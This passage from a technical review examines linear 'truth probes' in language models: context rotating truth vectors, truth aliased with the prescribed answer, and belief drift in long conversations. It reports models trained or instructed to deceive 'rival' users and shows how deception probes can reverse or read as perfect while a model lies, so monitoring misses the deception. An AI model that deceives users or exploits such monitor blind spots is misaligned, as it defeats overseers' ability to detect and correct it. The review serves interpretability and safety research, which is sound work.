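*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how far v turns when a model reads a relevant passage first. The study used four instruction-tuned models (SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B). The statements came from fact-checks, film plots, corporate lobbying and a set of synthetic claims, and the average passage length ranged from 51 to 658 words, depending on the source.

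For each statement they wrote four prompts, which told the model to support or refute it, with or without the passage. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its reply. The dataset's label then determined which of the two replies counted as true, and subtracting the activation for the false reply from that for the true one gave a "truth vector" for that statement. Writing v₀ for the vector without the passage and v₁ for the vector with it, the angle between them is

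α = arccos[v₁·v₀ / (|v₁| |v₀|)]

If a probe lies exactly along v₀, its ranking reverses once α passes 90 degrees, but a smaller α can reverse the ranking of a probe that starts at an angle to v₀, as in the whale example.

In all four models, the average angle went through three phases. In the early layers, the two vectors were almost perpendicular. The angle then fell sharply, though never to zero, and was smallest near layer 15 in Llama and Mistral and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. After that, it either levelled off or rose again, depending on the model and the dataset. The large angle in the early layers is probably weak evidence about the effect of context, because two unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are nearly always close to perpendicular, and probes at those layers usually classified truth poorly.

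Each synthetic claim came with one passage that agreed with what a model should have learned in training and another that contradicted it. Contradicting passages consistently produced larger angles, and in Llama, Mistral and Qwen the angle kept growing in the later layers. Adarsh and colleagues also replaced the passages with five kinds of irrelevant text, ranging from random characters to passages that belonged to other statements. At Llama's final layer, a contradicting passage turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did, while an agreeing passage turned it between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more. The effect of contradiction was nearly as large in Mistral but much weaker in the smaller models, and in Qwen it disappeared when the irrelevant text was ordinary prose. The dataset was designed around larger models, so these four may not have known some of the facts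 that the passages contradicted.

The passages also changed the length of the vectors. Adarsh and colleagues report the ratio of the squared lengths, |v₁|²/|v₀|², which was usually above 1 and peaked in the middle layers. At the final layer, its average ranged from 0.85 (Mistral on political fact-checks) to 1.34 (Llama on the synthetic claims with agreeing passages). For a single statement, a ratio of 1.34 means v is about 16% longer. Lengthening v widens the gap between the two scores but can't reverse their order.

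#### What the instruction to support or refute leaves open

The model is following an instruction in both activations of each pair. The truth vector is "support" minus "refute" for a true statement and "refute" minus "support" for a false one. Swapping the label therefore reverses the sign of both v₀ and v₁, which leaves the angle α and the ratio of lengths unchanged. The reported angles would be the same if the truth labels were assigned at random.

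The angles show that a passage changes the difference in activations between being about to support a statement and being about to refute it, and that a contradicting passage changes it more than an agreeing one. They cannot show which side of a factuality probe's boundary the statement falls on. It also matters where the activations are read, since the conversation experiments read them at a supplied answer, while the angles come from the token before the reply.

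The labels do matter once the vectors are averaged over many statements, because the "support" and "refute" parts then partly cancel. Adarsh and colleagues built probes and steering directions from such averages, and at the best layer and strength, steering switched the answer in nearly every case in three of the four models. But the reported angles were measured for single statements and then averaged. An average of 45 degrees could mean that all the vectors turned in the same direction, which would turn the axis, or that they turned in different directions, which would not. Comparing the averaged direction with and without passages would show which happened.

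The results also cover only the statements on which a model followed all four prompts, because the team excluded the rest. Llama followed the instructions for just 51% of the synthetic claims when the passage contradicted its training and 41% when the passage agreed with it.

#### Turning the probe instead of the activations

The sign of w·v depends only on the angle between w and v, so rotating either vector can reverse it. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, kept the activations fixed and moved w. In each of sixteen models, they fitted a probe to separate true statements from all others, then changed the labels on some statements that are neither true nor false and fitted it again. Some of these statements were about invented entities that could not have appeared in any model's training data, such as "The city of Norminsk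 is located in Jamoates". Others came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean.

Counting the invented statements as true changed 4.8% of the probe's verdicts for cities, 12.2% for medical uses of drugs and 40.6% for definitions of words. For definitions, the probe's new direction was often nearly perpendicular to the old one. Counting the fictional statements as true changed at most 8.2% of verdicts in any domain. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. Activations for well-known fiction form a separate cluster, whereas those for the invented statements lie close to those for real facts, so relabelling the invented statements shifts the probe's boundary into the real facts.

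This experiment doesn't change the context, so it can't explain the effect of a conversation, but it is relevant to the starting angle between w and v. If the choice of labels for a few marginal statements can rotate w this far, a probe may start far from the v of many questions it is supposed to judge, and a fairly small movement of the activations would then reverse its scores on them.

### Evidence that contents move separately

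In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) show more directly how contents move relative to a fixed probe. They fitted probes on standalone hypotheses, then applied them unchanged to the same kind of hypothesis after one or more premises. In one of their datasets, the hypotheses are answers to school science questions. A premise might state that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the hypothesis that its shortest day falls in June.

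With no premises, a logistic-regression probe on Llama 2 7B gave these hypotheses an average probability of 0.50. The average rose to 0.78 after premises that supported the hypothesis and fell to 0.24 after premises that contradicted it. The direction of the shift depended on how the premises related to the hypothesis, so it was not a common offset. This is ordinary reasoning from evidence, not a fault in the model, but the same kind of shift would move claims about chakras across the probe's decision boundary once a conversation has asserted enough of them.

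Much of the movement had nothing to do with evidence. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated statements and compared the resulting change in scores with the change caused by the real premises. For the same probe, the ratios were 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated statements, so irrelevant text moved the scores about as far as relevant information did. Fitting the probe on hypotheses with their premises lowered the ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. These ratios measure the size of each change but not its direction. Scores for individual questions can move a good deal in both directions and leave their sum about the same, which may be why the generic margin in the conversation experiments looked so steady.

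The experiments also suggest how a conversation might move particular statements along a probe's direction. In Llama 2 13B, Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of premises towards the "false" end of the direction and then used the probe to score related hypotheses. The probe gave lower probabilities, by up to about ten percentage points, to hypotheses that followed from the premises, and higher probabilities to those that conflicted with them. The position of an earlier statement along the direction therefore helps determine the positions of later, related statements. In OLMo 7B, the later layers of the instruction-tuned version depended more on whether the text affirmed or denied a premise than those of the version it was compared with. Schouten and colleagues take this to mean that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against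 its own assessment. After a chatbot has described the power of chakras for fifty turns, its context contains many such assertions.

Context may normally move different contents differently, not only along a truth axis. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, found across six model families that context moves each concept differently. These displacements were regular enough that those in one model predicted unseen ones in others better than chance. The result makes it less plausible that a common offset fully explains the effect of context, but the study covered concepts in general, so what happens along a truth axis remains open.

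### Probes that survive a supplied passage

Some evidence suggests that probes can keep working when the context changes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted probes on plain factual statements and applied them, in Llama 3.1 8B, to tasks in which the prompt contains the relevant text. The probes transferred to all of these tasks, which included science questions and yes/no questions with a supporting passage, and news article summaries, some with invented details. On a multiple-choice exam, results were also almost the same whether the prompt contained five right example answers or two right ones followed by three wrong ones.

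Bao and colleagues set a lenient criterion for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5. This requires little more than an angle of less than 90 degrees between v and w for most questions. The vectors could have turned a long way, as Adarsh and colleagues found they do, and the probes would still have passed. In a more practical test, which used trivia questions without a passage, 55.3% of all the model's sampled answers were correct, compared with 64.1% of those a probe classed as true.

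The tasks were also unlikely to make the contents change sides. A passage in a reading-comprehension test normally supports the correct answer, so the facts and the context agree. Bao and colleagues distinguish factual correctness from faithfulness to a text, because a model that faithfully follows a false passage gives a factually wrong answer. Their transfer results are good evidence that a passage does not rotate the whole axis by more than 90 degrees, but they don't show whether a conversation that argues against the facts can move the contents about its own topic to the other side.

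In the same experiments, examples in the prompt improved the logistic-regression probe's ranking of answers to the science and yes/no questions but made its probabilities less accurate. Bao and colleagues suspect that the probe became overconfident. A longer v would cause overconfidence by pushing the scores of a pair further apart and the probabilities towards 0 and 1, but nobody has checked whether this is the cause.

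Finally, Bao and colleagues found that the axis is more consistent in more capable models. Probes fitted on affirmative statements failed on the negated versions in all six topics for Llama 2 7B, but succeeded in all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. This can be reconciled with the finding that conversations reverse the readings more strongly in larger versions of Gemma if larger models have a more consistent axis and also move contents along it more readily. A probe for such a model would do better on every test in a neutral context, but its scores would still reverse on the topic of a persuasive conversation.

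## Why fitting on truthful answers leaves a probe's meaning undecided

After the opposite-day experiment, Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their first factuality probe had measured which answer the model treats as correct behaviour. More ordinary questions could not have confirmed or ruled this out, because the labels "true" and "called for here" agree on every such example. This complete agreement between two candidate labels on the fitting data is called aliasing.

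### One probe with two possible names

The argument that aliasing leaves a probe's meaning open has three premises.

1. Fitting uses only activations and labels. If two properties give the same labels to the same activations, they yield the same w and b.
2. Where the task calls for truthful answers, an answer is true exactly when it is the answer called for.
3. The two properties come apart in some of the contexts where people want to use the probe, such as when a user requests wrong answers or when a model has learned to deceive.

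If the fitting examples all come from contexts where the task calls for truthful answers, fitting a "truth probe" and fitting a "called-for-answer probe" are the same computation, because the labels are identical. For the same reason, held-out questions from those contexts can't show which property the probe tracks. But in contexts where the task calls for false answers, the two probes would be expected to give opposite outputs.

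It is still unclear what the probe's score means, even though a regression with a penalty on large weights normally has one best w. This ambiguity doesn't imply that the model has two separate directions.

When more than one direction fits the labels, the penalty on a probe's weights can determine which one the probe uses. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. The second is 3 for an answer that the situation calls for and −3 for one that it doesn't. Ordinary contexts call for true answers, so a true answer has the activation (1, 3) and a false one has (−1, −3). Many directions separate these, and the penalty selects the one that needs the smallest weights, which is proportional to (1, 3).

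If a user then asks for wrong answers, the true answer moves to (1, −3) and scores 1 − 9 = −8, while the false answer scores 8. The probe's scores have reversed, although the first entry still records the truth perfectly. If the truth entry had been ±3 and the other ±1, the same procedure would have given w = (3, 1), and the true answer would have scored 9 − 1 = 8. The sign of the score depends on which property the model represents with larger numbers, and the labels don't affect which one that is.

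Adding equally many examples from the second context, labelled by truth, makes the regression give the second entry a weight of zero. That entry now takes both signs among the true answers, so it no longer helps to predict the label.

### A game with allies and rivals

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) introduces a game in which the experimenter can control these labels. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit's value. To play well, the model must tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

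The model answers with one letter from a code in the user's message, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The letters and their meanings change on every trial. Jayabahu recorded four labels, shown here for a trial with that code and a secret bit of 1:

| Label | Definition | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | the answer the task prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Token | whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) alphabetically | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
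| Emitted | the model's own answer, translated back into a bit | depends on the model | depends on the model |

The experiment uses a changing code because the probe reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. If the model answered with the digit itself, a probe could succeed on ally trials by detecting the upcoming digit. With random letters, the upcoming letter gives almost no information about the bit.

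Some of the models learned the game through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for telling allies the truth and deceiving rivals. Others had no such training and were simply instructed to deceive rivals. For each model, Jayabahu fitted two logistic regressions to predict the secret bit, one on ally trials alone (the ally-fit probe) and one on ally and rival trials together (the mixed-fit probe), then scored both on held-out rival trials. Both probes predict the bit before the model has answered, whereas a factuality probe scores a supplied answer.

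#### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

On ally trials truth and action are the same label, so the ally-fit probe can be scored under either name. Take a random rival trial with a secret bit of 1 and another with a secret bit of 0, and write s₁ and s₀ for their scores. As a truth probe, its AUROC is

A(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

On rival trials the prescribed answer is the opposite of the bit, so the positive examples for action are the trials whose bit is 0:

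A(action) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₀ = s₁)

One score must be larger than the other or equal to it, so the probabilities add up to 1 and

A(action) = 1 − A(truth)

This holds for every model at every layer. Jayabahu confirmed it to within rounding error in 751 combinations of model configuration and layer. That confirmation is a check on the code and adds no evidence about the models. An AUROC of 0.006 for truth is the same finding as an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

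### What the probes recovered

In the main experiment, Gemma-2-9B learned through reinforcement learning to answer every rival falsely. At the final layer, the ally-fit probe's AUROC averaged 0.006 over three training runs, while the mixed-fit probe scored 1.000 in all three on the same activations. A linear probe could therefore still recover the secret bit, although someone with only the ally-fit result might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

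| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fit AUROC | Mixed-fit AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with larger steps or batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained with revised rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with the original settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
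| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the reward-trained Gemma, the directions of the mixed-fit and ally-fit probes were about 58 degrees apart at the final layer. The mixed-fit probe is therefore not just the ally-fit probe with its sign reversed, which would put them 180 degrees apart. In the early layers, the two directions nearly coincided, and the ally-fit probe also ranked rival trials correctly. It began to fail on those trials a little over halfway through the 42 layers.

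#### The models whose probes did not reverse

The last two models in the table never learned to deceive rivals selectively. One output "1" for every rival, and the other output "0". Since the secret bit is 1 about half the time, either constant output produces a deception rate near 50%.

Their ally-fit probes are informative because each candidate label implies a different score. A probe that followed the prescribed answer would have scored near 0. One that followed the model's own answer would have scored near 0.5, because that answer never varied. Scores of 0.815 and 0.969 fit the truth interpretation much better. The two Llama models in the table began as the same base model and learned the same task with different training settings, yet the probe tracked the prescribed answer in one and mostly tracked the truth in the other. The labels on the ally trials did not indicate which would happen.

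Jayabahu looked for something that would predict the reversal. The frequency of deception did not, since the instructed Gemma's probe reversed at a deception rate of 79.7%, while an instructed Mistral model, in a version of the game without the letter code, deceived every rival and its probe still had an AUROC of 0.970. That Mistral model also answered allies truthfully only 53% of the time, so it was hardly doing what the game required. Among models that told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and deceived rivals at least 99% of the time, every ally-fit probe reversed, and the highest AUROC was 0.056.

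Reward training also seemed at first to affect the probe's score. In Llama, the probe scored 0.000 when the model had been trained by reward to deceive and at least 0.985 when it was told to deceive, but the instructed model was also worse at the game. In eight pairs from other model families where both the trained and the instructed model played perfectly, all the probes scored 0.000. The difference in Llama is therefore poor evidence that models trained to deceive conceal more than models told to deceive.

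The reversal can also come late in training. In three runs with Llama, the final-layer AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was deceiving rivals at least 90% of the time, then collapsed. A developer tracking it would have seen a perfect score for most of the run, including when the model was already lying to rivals on 53% of trials.

Jayabahu also cites two earlier studies that reported AUROCs of about 0.37 for deception probes, but does not claim that aliasing caused those results. Below-chance scores can have other causes. The experiments show only that a below-chance score doesn't prove the model has lost the information.

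### Refitting a probe in each context

Fitting a new probe on the truthful answers in each context also makes comparisons between contexts ambiguous. The score in context c is w_c·h_c, where w_c is the probe's direction and h_c is the activation, so if the AUROC varies, the variation might come from the activations or from the probe. A frozen probe, fitted once with direction w₀, gives the score w₀·h_c, so any variation must come from the activations.

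Jayabahu compared the two approaches using 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, all given to the same Llama-3.1-8B model without the letter code. The versions ranged from a suggestion to consider whether revealing the value was wise to a demand to lie to every rival without exception. The frozen probe was fitted on ally trials under one standard instruction, then applied under the other 14. Its AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000.

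The gap was largest under the most forceful instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so no check on truthful answers would have revealed that the refitted probe ranked nearly all the rival trials backwards.

Differences in the model's behaviour do not explain the spread. Llama deceived rivals on 80.3% of trials under one instruction and 80.5% under another, but the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Across 12 pairs of instructions with deception rates within five percentage points, the median difference in AUROC was 0.335 with refitted probes. With the frozen probe, it was 0.025 across the ten pairs that could be compared.

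This hazard does not explain the reversals in long conversations, because Lampinen and colleagues used the same direction at every turn. Their procedure tests metric invariance, whereas refitted probes can test only configural invariance.

#### A case where the frozen probe did worse

Freezing a probe does not guarantee a better measurement. In another version of the game, the bit is not stated in the prompt, so the model has to infer it. For example, one queue holds 74 items and another holds 21, and the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. Here the bit is 0, but reversing the rule or swapping the numbers would make it 1.

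Jayabahu took mixed-fit probes from the original game and applied them unchanged to this version. On the reward-trained Gemma, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. The comparison is imperfect because the two were scored on different sets of trials, and the model deceived rivals on only 23.5% of them. Still, the unchanged probes alone would have suggested that the bit was missing or reversed, even though a refitted linear probe could recover it perfectly. Their failure also shows that a direction can separate truth from the prescribed answer in one task without keeping that meaning in the next.

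### How much the recovered bit shows

The main weakness of the result is that the prompt contains the secret bit. A perfect mixed-fit probe may be detecting a copy of the bit that the model has carried forward, which is much easier than detecting whether a model represents an unverified claim as true.

The queue version partly addresses this. In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed-fit probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But this model answered allies correctly only 73.3% of the time and deceived rivals on only 54.5% of trials, and three attempts to teach models the queue version through reinforcement learning failed. The central finding has therefore not been reproduced for a fact that the model must work out. That would require a consistently deceptive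 model whose ally-fit probe scores near zero while the truth remains perfectly readable.

Mixed fitting also used about 700 examples, while the ally-fit probe used about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare the two using equal numbers. The score of 1.000 shows that the bit is linearly recoverable, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels and how much from the extra data.

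The need for labelled deceptive examples is a bigger obstacle for monitoring. These examples are easy to produce in the game because the experimenter knows the bit and who is asking. A developer who has not yet caught a model deceiving anyone may have none, and Jayabahu offers no way to identify a truth probe without them.

A model also need not use a bit that a probe can read. Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma along the mixed-fit direction at strengths of up to 1.35 times the typical activation length, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. In the instructed Gemma, steering had a visible effect only when the secret bit was 1. Across the range of strengths, the share of truthful answers on those trials varied between 36.5% and 52.4% with the mixed-fit direction and between 16.1% and 92.9% with the ally-fit one, so the mixed-fit direction had less influence on the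 model's output even though it measured the truth better.

Attempts to test use by deleting the bit were inconclusive, because a new probe could still partly recover it afterwards.

### The same ambiguity in earlier work

Aliasing can occur without deception. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) examines why probes fitted on affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", often fail on negated ones. It identifies two directions. The first separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. The second also separates them, but true and false swap sides when the statement is negated. Because both directions separate true from false among affirmative statements, a probe fitted only on those picks up a mixture of the two. Adding negated statements distinguishes the directions, just as adding rival trials distinguishes truth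 from the prescribed answer.

This does not prove that the remaining direction represents truth itself. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a co-author acknowledged that the general direction might still be a combination of other features, since the team could not examine every change of context. The co-author cited the direction's success on new topics and on lies told by a model in realistic scenarios, but agreed that many more tests were needed.

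#### Models trained to answer as Alice or Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) came closest to Jayabahu's argument. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In addition problems containing "Bob", for instance, the model accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 52 + 31 = 93. A probe fitted on prompts containing "Alice" could represent either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output, and they tested which by applying the probe to prompts containing "Bob".

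In the middle layers, probes usually still tracked the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when Bob's questions were also harder than those used for fitting. In later layers, the probes sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommended using the earliest layer where a probe performs almost as well as at its best layer.

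That recommendation would also have helped in Jayabahu's game, where the ally-fit probe worked until past the middle of the network. It would not have helped in the conversations about consciousness and chakras, because the reversals there appeared as soon as factuality became decodable. This may be because Bob's errors and the lies to rivals follow rules for producing an output, which a model can apply late in its computation, whereas a long conversation may affect how the model processes the question much earlier. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

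#### Fitting without labels

If labels create the ambiguity, it may seem better to do without them, as contrast-consistent search does by relying on consistency alone. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of a question can satisfy its formula perfectly. Let f be such a property, equal to 0 or 1, and set p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f. Then

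[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)² = [f − f]² + min(f, 1 − f)² = 0

which is the lowest value possible. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express every such property or that fitting will find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The probes' accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to 50%, while many of them identified the added word perfectly.

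In a more realistic test, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The team cautioned that the probes might only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. The team still expected future unsupervised methods to have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it simulates, since both can be perfectly consistent.

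Logistic regression with labels worked well in all these experiments. The added words and opinions varied independently of the correct labels, so they did not help the regression predict them. Labels protect against such distractions, but not against a property that matches the correct label in every example.

A model's own judgement of an answer is one such property, or nearly so, because models usually endorse correct answers and reject wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases where the model's judgement conflicted with correctness. Directions derived from correctness labels often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. In all four models tested, a direction associated with self-judgement transferred between mathematical reasoning and factual recall. This weakens one of the main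 arguments for truth directions, that they work on unfamiliar topics, because a probe for either property will transfer if self-judgement and truth agree on both topics.

### What opposite day leaves undecided

Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to their fitting data, a form of mixed fitting that separated the true answer from the one the user requested. But the refitted probe still reversed in the long conversations.

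One explanation is that another label, such as "what this speaker would sincerely assert", still coincided with truth in the training examples. On opposite day, the assistant says that the Earth is larger than the Sun because it is playing a game, and it would presumably say the opposite if asked to be serious. The true answer and the speaker's sincere answer therefore agree both in the empty context and on opposite day, so no regression on those examples could distinguish them.

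In the chakras conversation, where the speaker presents its claims as real, the speaker's sincere answers differ from the truth mainly on chakras, since nothing it has said gives it a reason to change its mind about sound in a vacuum. A probe that followed the speaker's sincere answers would keep its ranking on generic science questions and reverse it on chakras, as the actual probe did. It would also swing back and forth when the model played both sides of an argument about consciousness, which the actual probe did too.

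The match does not prove that the probe measures this. If the probe tracked what the recent text supports, we would expect many of the same results. The probe might also track what the model itself treats as true, and the conversation might change that rather than only the model's role. The fitting data are compatible with all three interpretations.

The list of alternatives is not short. von Klinski and colleagues tested three of them by building examples in which each one opposed the truth:

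- For likelihood, a scoring rule in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, and worked examples followed it, so that a wrong answer became the more probable continuation.
- For the beliefs of a persona, the system prompt described a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- For compliance, the prompt requested an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer came in square brackets.

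All eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one of these tests. Their own probe, trained partly on instructed wrong answers, passed all three. This is good evidence that likelihood, persona belief and compliance do not explain its scores, but any other property that agreed with the truth throughout its training data would need its own test.

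## Does the representation follow the world, the model's belief or the role being played?

The opposite-day examples left open several properties that a "factuality" score might track. Four candidates differ in what can change them.

| Construct | What the score would reflect | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in the world | whether the answer is true | only the facts |
| Standing knowledge | the answer the model learned in training, right or wrong | further training |
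| Revised belief | what the model treats as true, given the whole conversation | further training or new text |
| Speaker's view | what the character now speaking would sincerely hold | further training, new text or a change of speaker |

Truth and the model's standing knowledge differ only on questions the model gets wrong. On those questions, Lu's directions often matched the model's judgement, so a probe's score is probably closer to what the model knows than to the facts. It is harder to tell a revised belief from a speaker's view, because changing the speaker nearly always adds new text.

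### Two copies arguing, a story and the model's own false claims

Three of the conversation experiments are hard cases for these constructs.

| Construct | Two copies argue about their consciousness | Story about a conscious model | Model's own false claims about chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in the world | no change | no change | no change |
| Standing knowledge | no change | no change | no change |
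| Revised belief | settles with the balance of argument | little change | reverses, if the claims count as evidence |
| Speaker's view | swings with the side being played | little change | reverses |
| Result | swung with the side being played | small shift | reversed |

The chakras conversation alone shows that neither truth nor the model's standing knowledge can fully explain what the representation follows. The conversation changed neither the facts nor the model's weights, yet the ranking reversed. Truth or standing knowledge could still explain the scores on the generic questions, which held up, but a probe that tracks knowledge on one topic and something else on another doesn't have one fixed meaning.

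The story can't distinguish the model's belief from the role being played. Both predict little change, because fiction is poor evidence about the world and the author of a story does not normally share its characters' opinions. The chakras conversation can't distinguish them either, because Gemma's earlier turns supply text in favour of the claims and also establish a character who believes them.

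Only the argument distinguishes between the two explanations, and it favours the speaker's view. But the context could also be revising a belief. Each change of side comes just after a fresh argument for that side, so a belief based much more on recent text than on older text would swing too. Ruling this out would require keeping the last message the same and changing only who speaks next.

### Why predicting text would tie truth to context

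The way language models learn may explain why their representation of truth depends on the conversation. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can therefore predict the next words better by giving more probability to another falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat.

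In one collection of news articles, annotators marked whether each reported event really happened. Among the mentions with a definite verdict, 2.09% were false. If false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

To see whether such clustering is enough to produce a truth direction, Ravfogel and colleagues trained very small transformers on artificial text. Each example contains two facts, with the form "subject, attribute, subject, attribute". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the correct attributes can compare the first one with its memory, work out which kind of example it is reading and decide how far to rely on memory for the second. When there are many possible attributes, this saves

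H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the prediction of the second attribute. The saving is a full bit when half the examples are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the small model learned the distinction. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and after around 7,500 a linear probe could suddenly separate true examples from false ones.

Llama 3 8B shows the same sensitivity to context. The probability of correctly completing a factual sentence was 4.55 times lower when it followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. Steering towards the "true" end of the model's truth direction tended to raise that probability again.

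This explains why a model would let context affect truth, but it does not predict the reversals. In the artificial text, a single true-or-false flag covers the whole example and false attributes are random, so a false statement at the start makes the model less sure of everything that follows. If Gemma worked this way, a conversation about chakras should also have made it worse at questions about sound and vacuums, but it answered general questions almost as well as before. To produce the reversals, a model would need to track more than one flag per passage. For example, it could represent writers who are reliable on some topics and wrong in predictable ways on others. Ravfogel and colleagues relate their hypothesis to earlier "persona" explanations of this kind and acknowledge that real falsehoods are far from random.

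#### New meanings beside old ones

Context can also reorganise representations that have nothing to do with truth. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed ordinary words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words produced by wandering from neighbour to neighbour, without describing the grid. By about 1,400 words, the average activations for the words formed a grid when plotted along the two directions in which they varied most.

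The result was different when the words already had a strong order. Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The usual Monday-to-Sunday circle stayed in the two directions of greatest variation, while the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. Given enough context, the model still followed the scrambled order in its answers.

The test shows that a model can act on a meaning supplied by the context while its activations still hold the meaning learned in training. It concerned weekdays, so it can only suggest what happens to facts. Gemma's prior knowledge about chakras may likewise have remained in its activations during the conversation, in directions that the probe did not use, but nobody has looked for it there.

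### Context as evidence, and what the evidence is about

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the effect of context as the updating of a belief. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered questions like a particular persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They also steered it towards that persona. Writing o for the odds that the model assigns to the persona, their formula is

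log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. b is the log-odds before any examples, a is the effect of steering, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α makes each further example count for less. The probability that the model answers as the persona would is 1/(1 + e^(−log o)).

With the invented values b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and no steering, the log-odds are −6 + √N. After 16 examples the log-odds are −2, which is a probability of 0.12. The probability rises to 0.5 after 36 examples and 0.88 after 64. A persona that looked negligible for most of a conversation can therefore become dominant fairly quickly. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces the number of examples needed to reach a probability of 0.5 from 36 to 16.

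The fitted formula predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages of the model's answers, not to the scores of a truth probe. The "belief" in the formula is also about which persona the text calls for, not directly about whether that persona's opinions are true. The formula's success is therefore equally consistent with the model playing a role and with the model having been persuaded.

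Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured changes in stated opinions on a larger scale in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model for its position, had it debate, read or do research, and then asked again. GPT-5's stated positions had a shift rate of 54.7% after ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions. For Grok 4, the rate was 27.2% on political questions after it read long texts by political writers. Research alone had much less effect, with a rate of 1.7% for GPT-5.

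Geng and colleagues also gave the models tools whose use implied a position, and the models often changed their choice of tool too. GPT-5 did so 40.6% of the time after debate. This makes it harder to dismiss the changes as only a difference in how the models talk. But persuasion by evidence seems a less likely explanation, because blanking out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each political question did not consistently reduce the shift. They attribute the change to the overall framing of the texts rather than to particular information. They did not examine internal representations, so their results can't show what a factuality probe would have registered.

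### Role-play or revised belief

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) is the classic statement of the role-play reading. A language model continues text. Given the opening of a dialogue, it produces what the character described there would plausibly say, and everything said afterwards adds to the description. The model maintains a range of characters consistent with the text so far and narrows the range as the conversation proceeds, but never to a single character.

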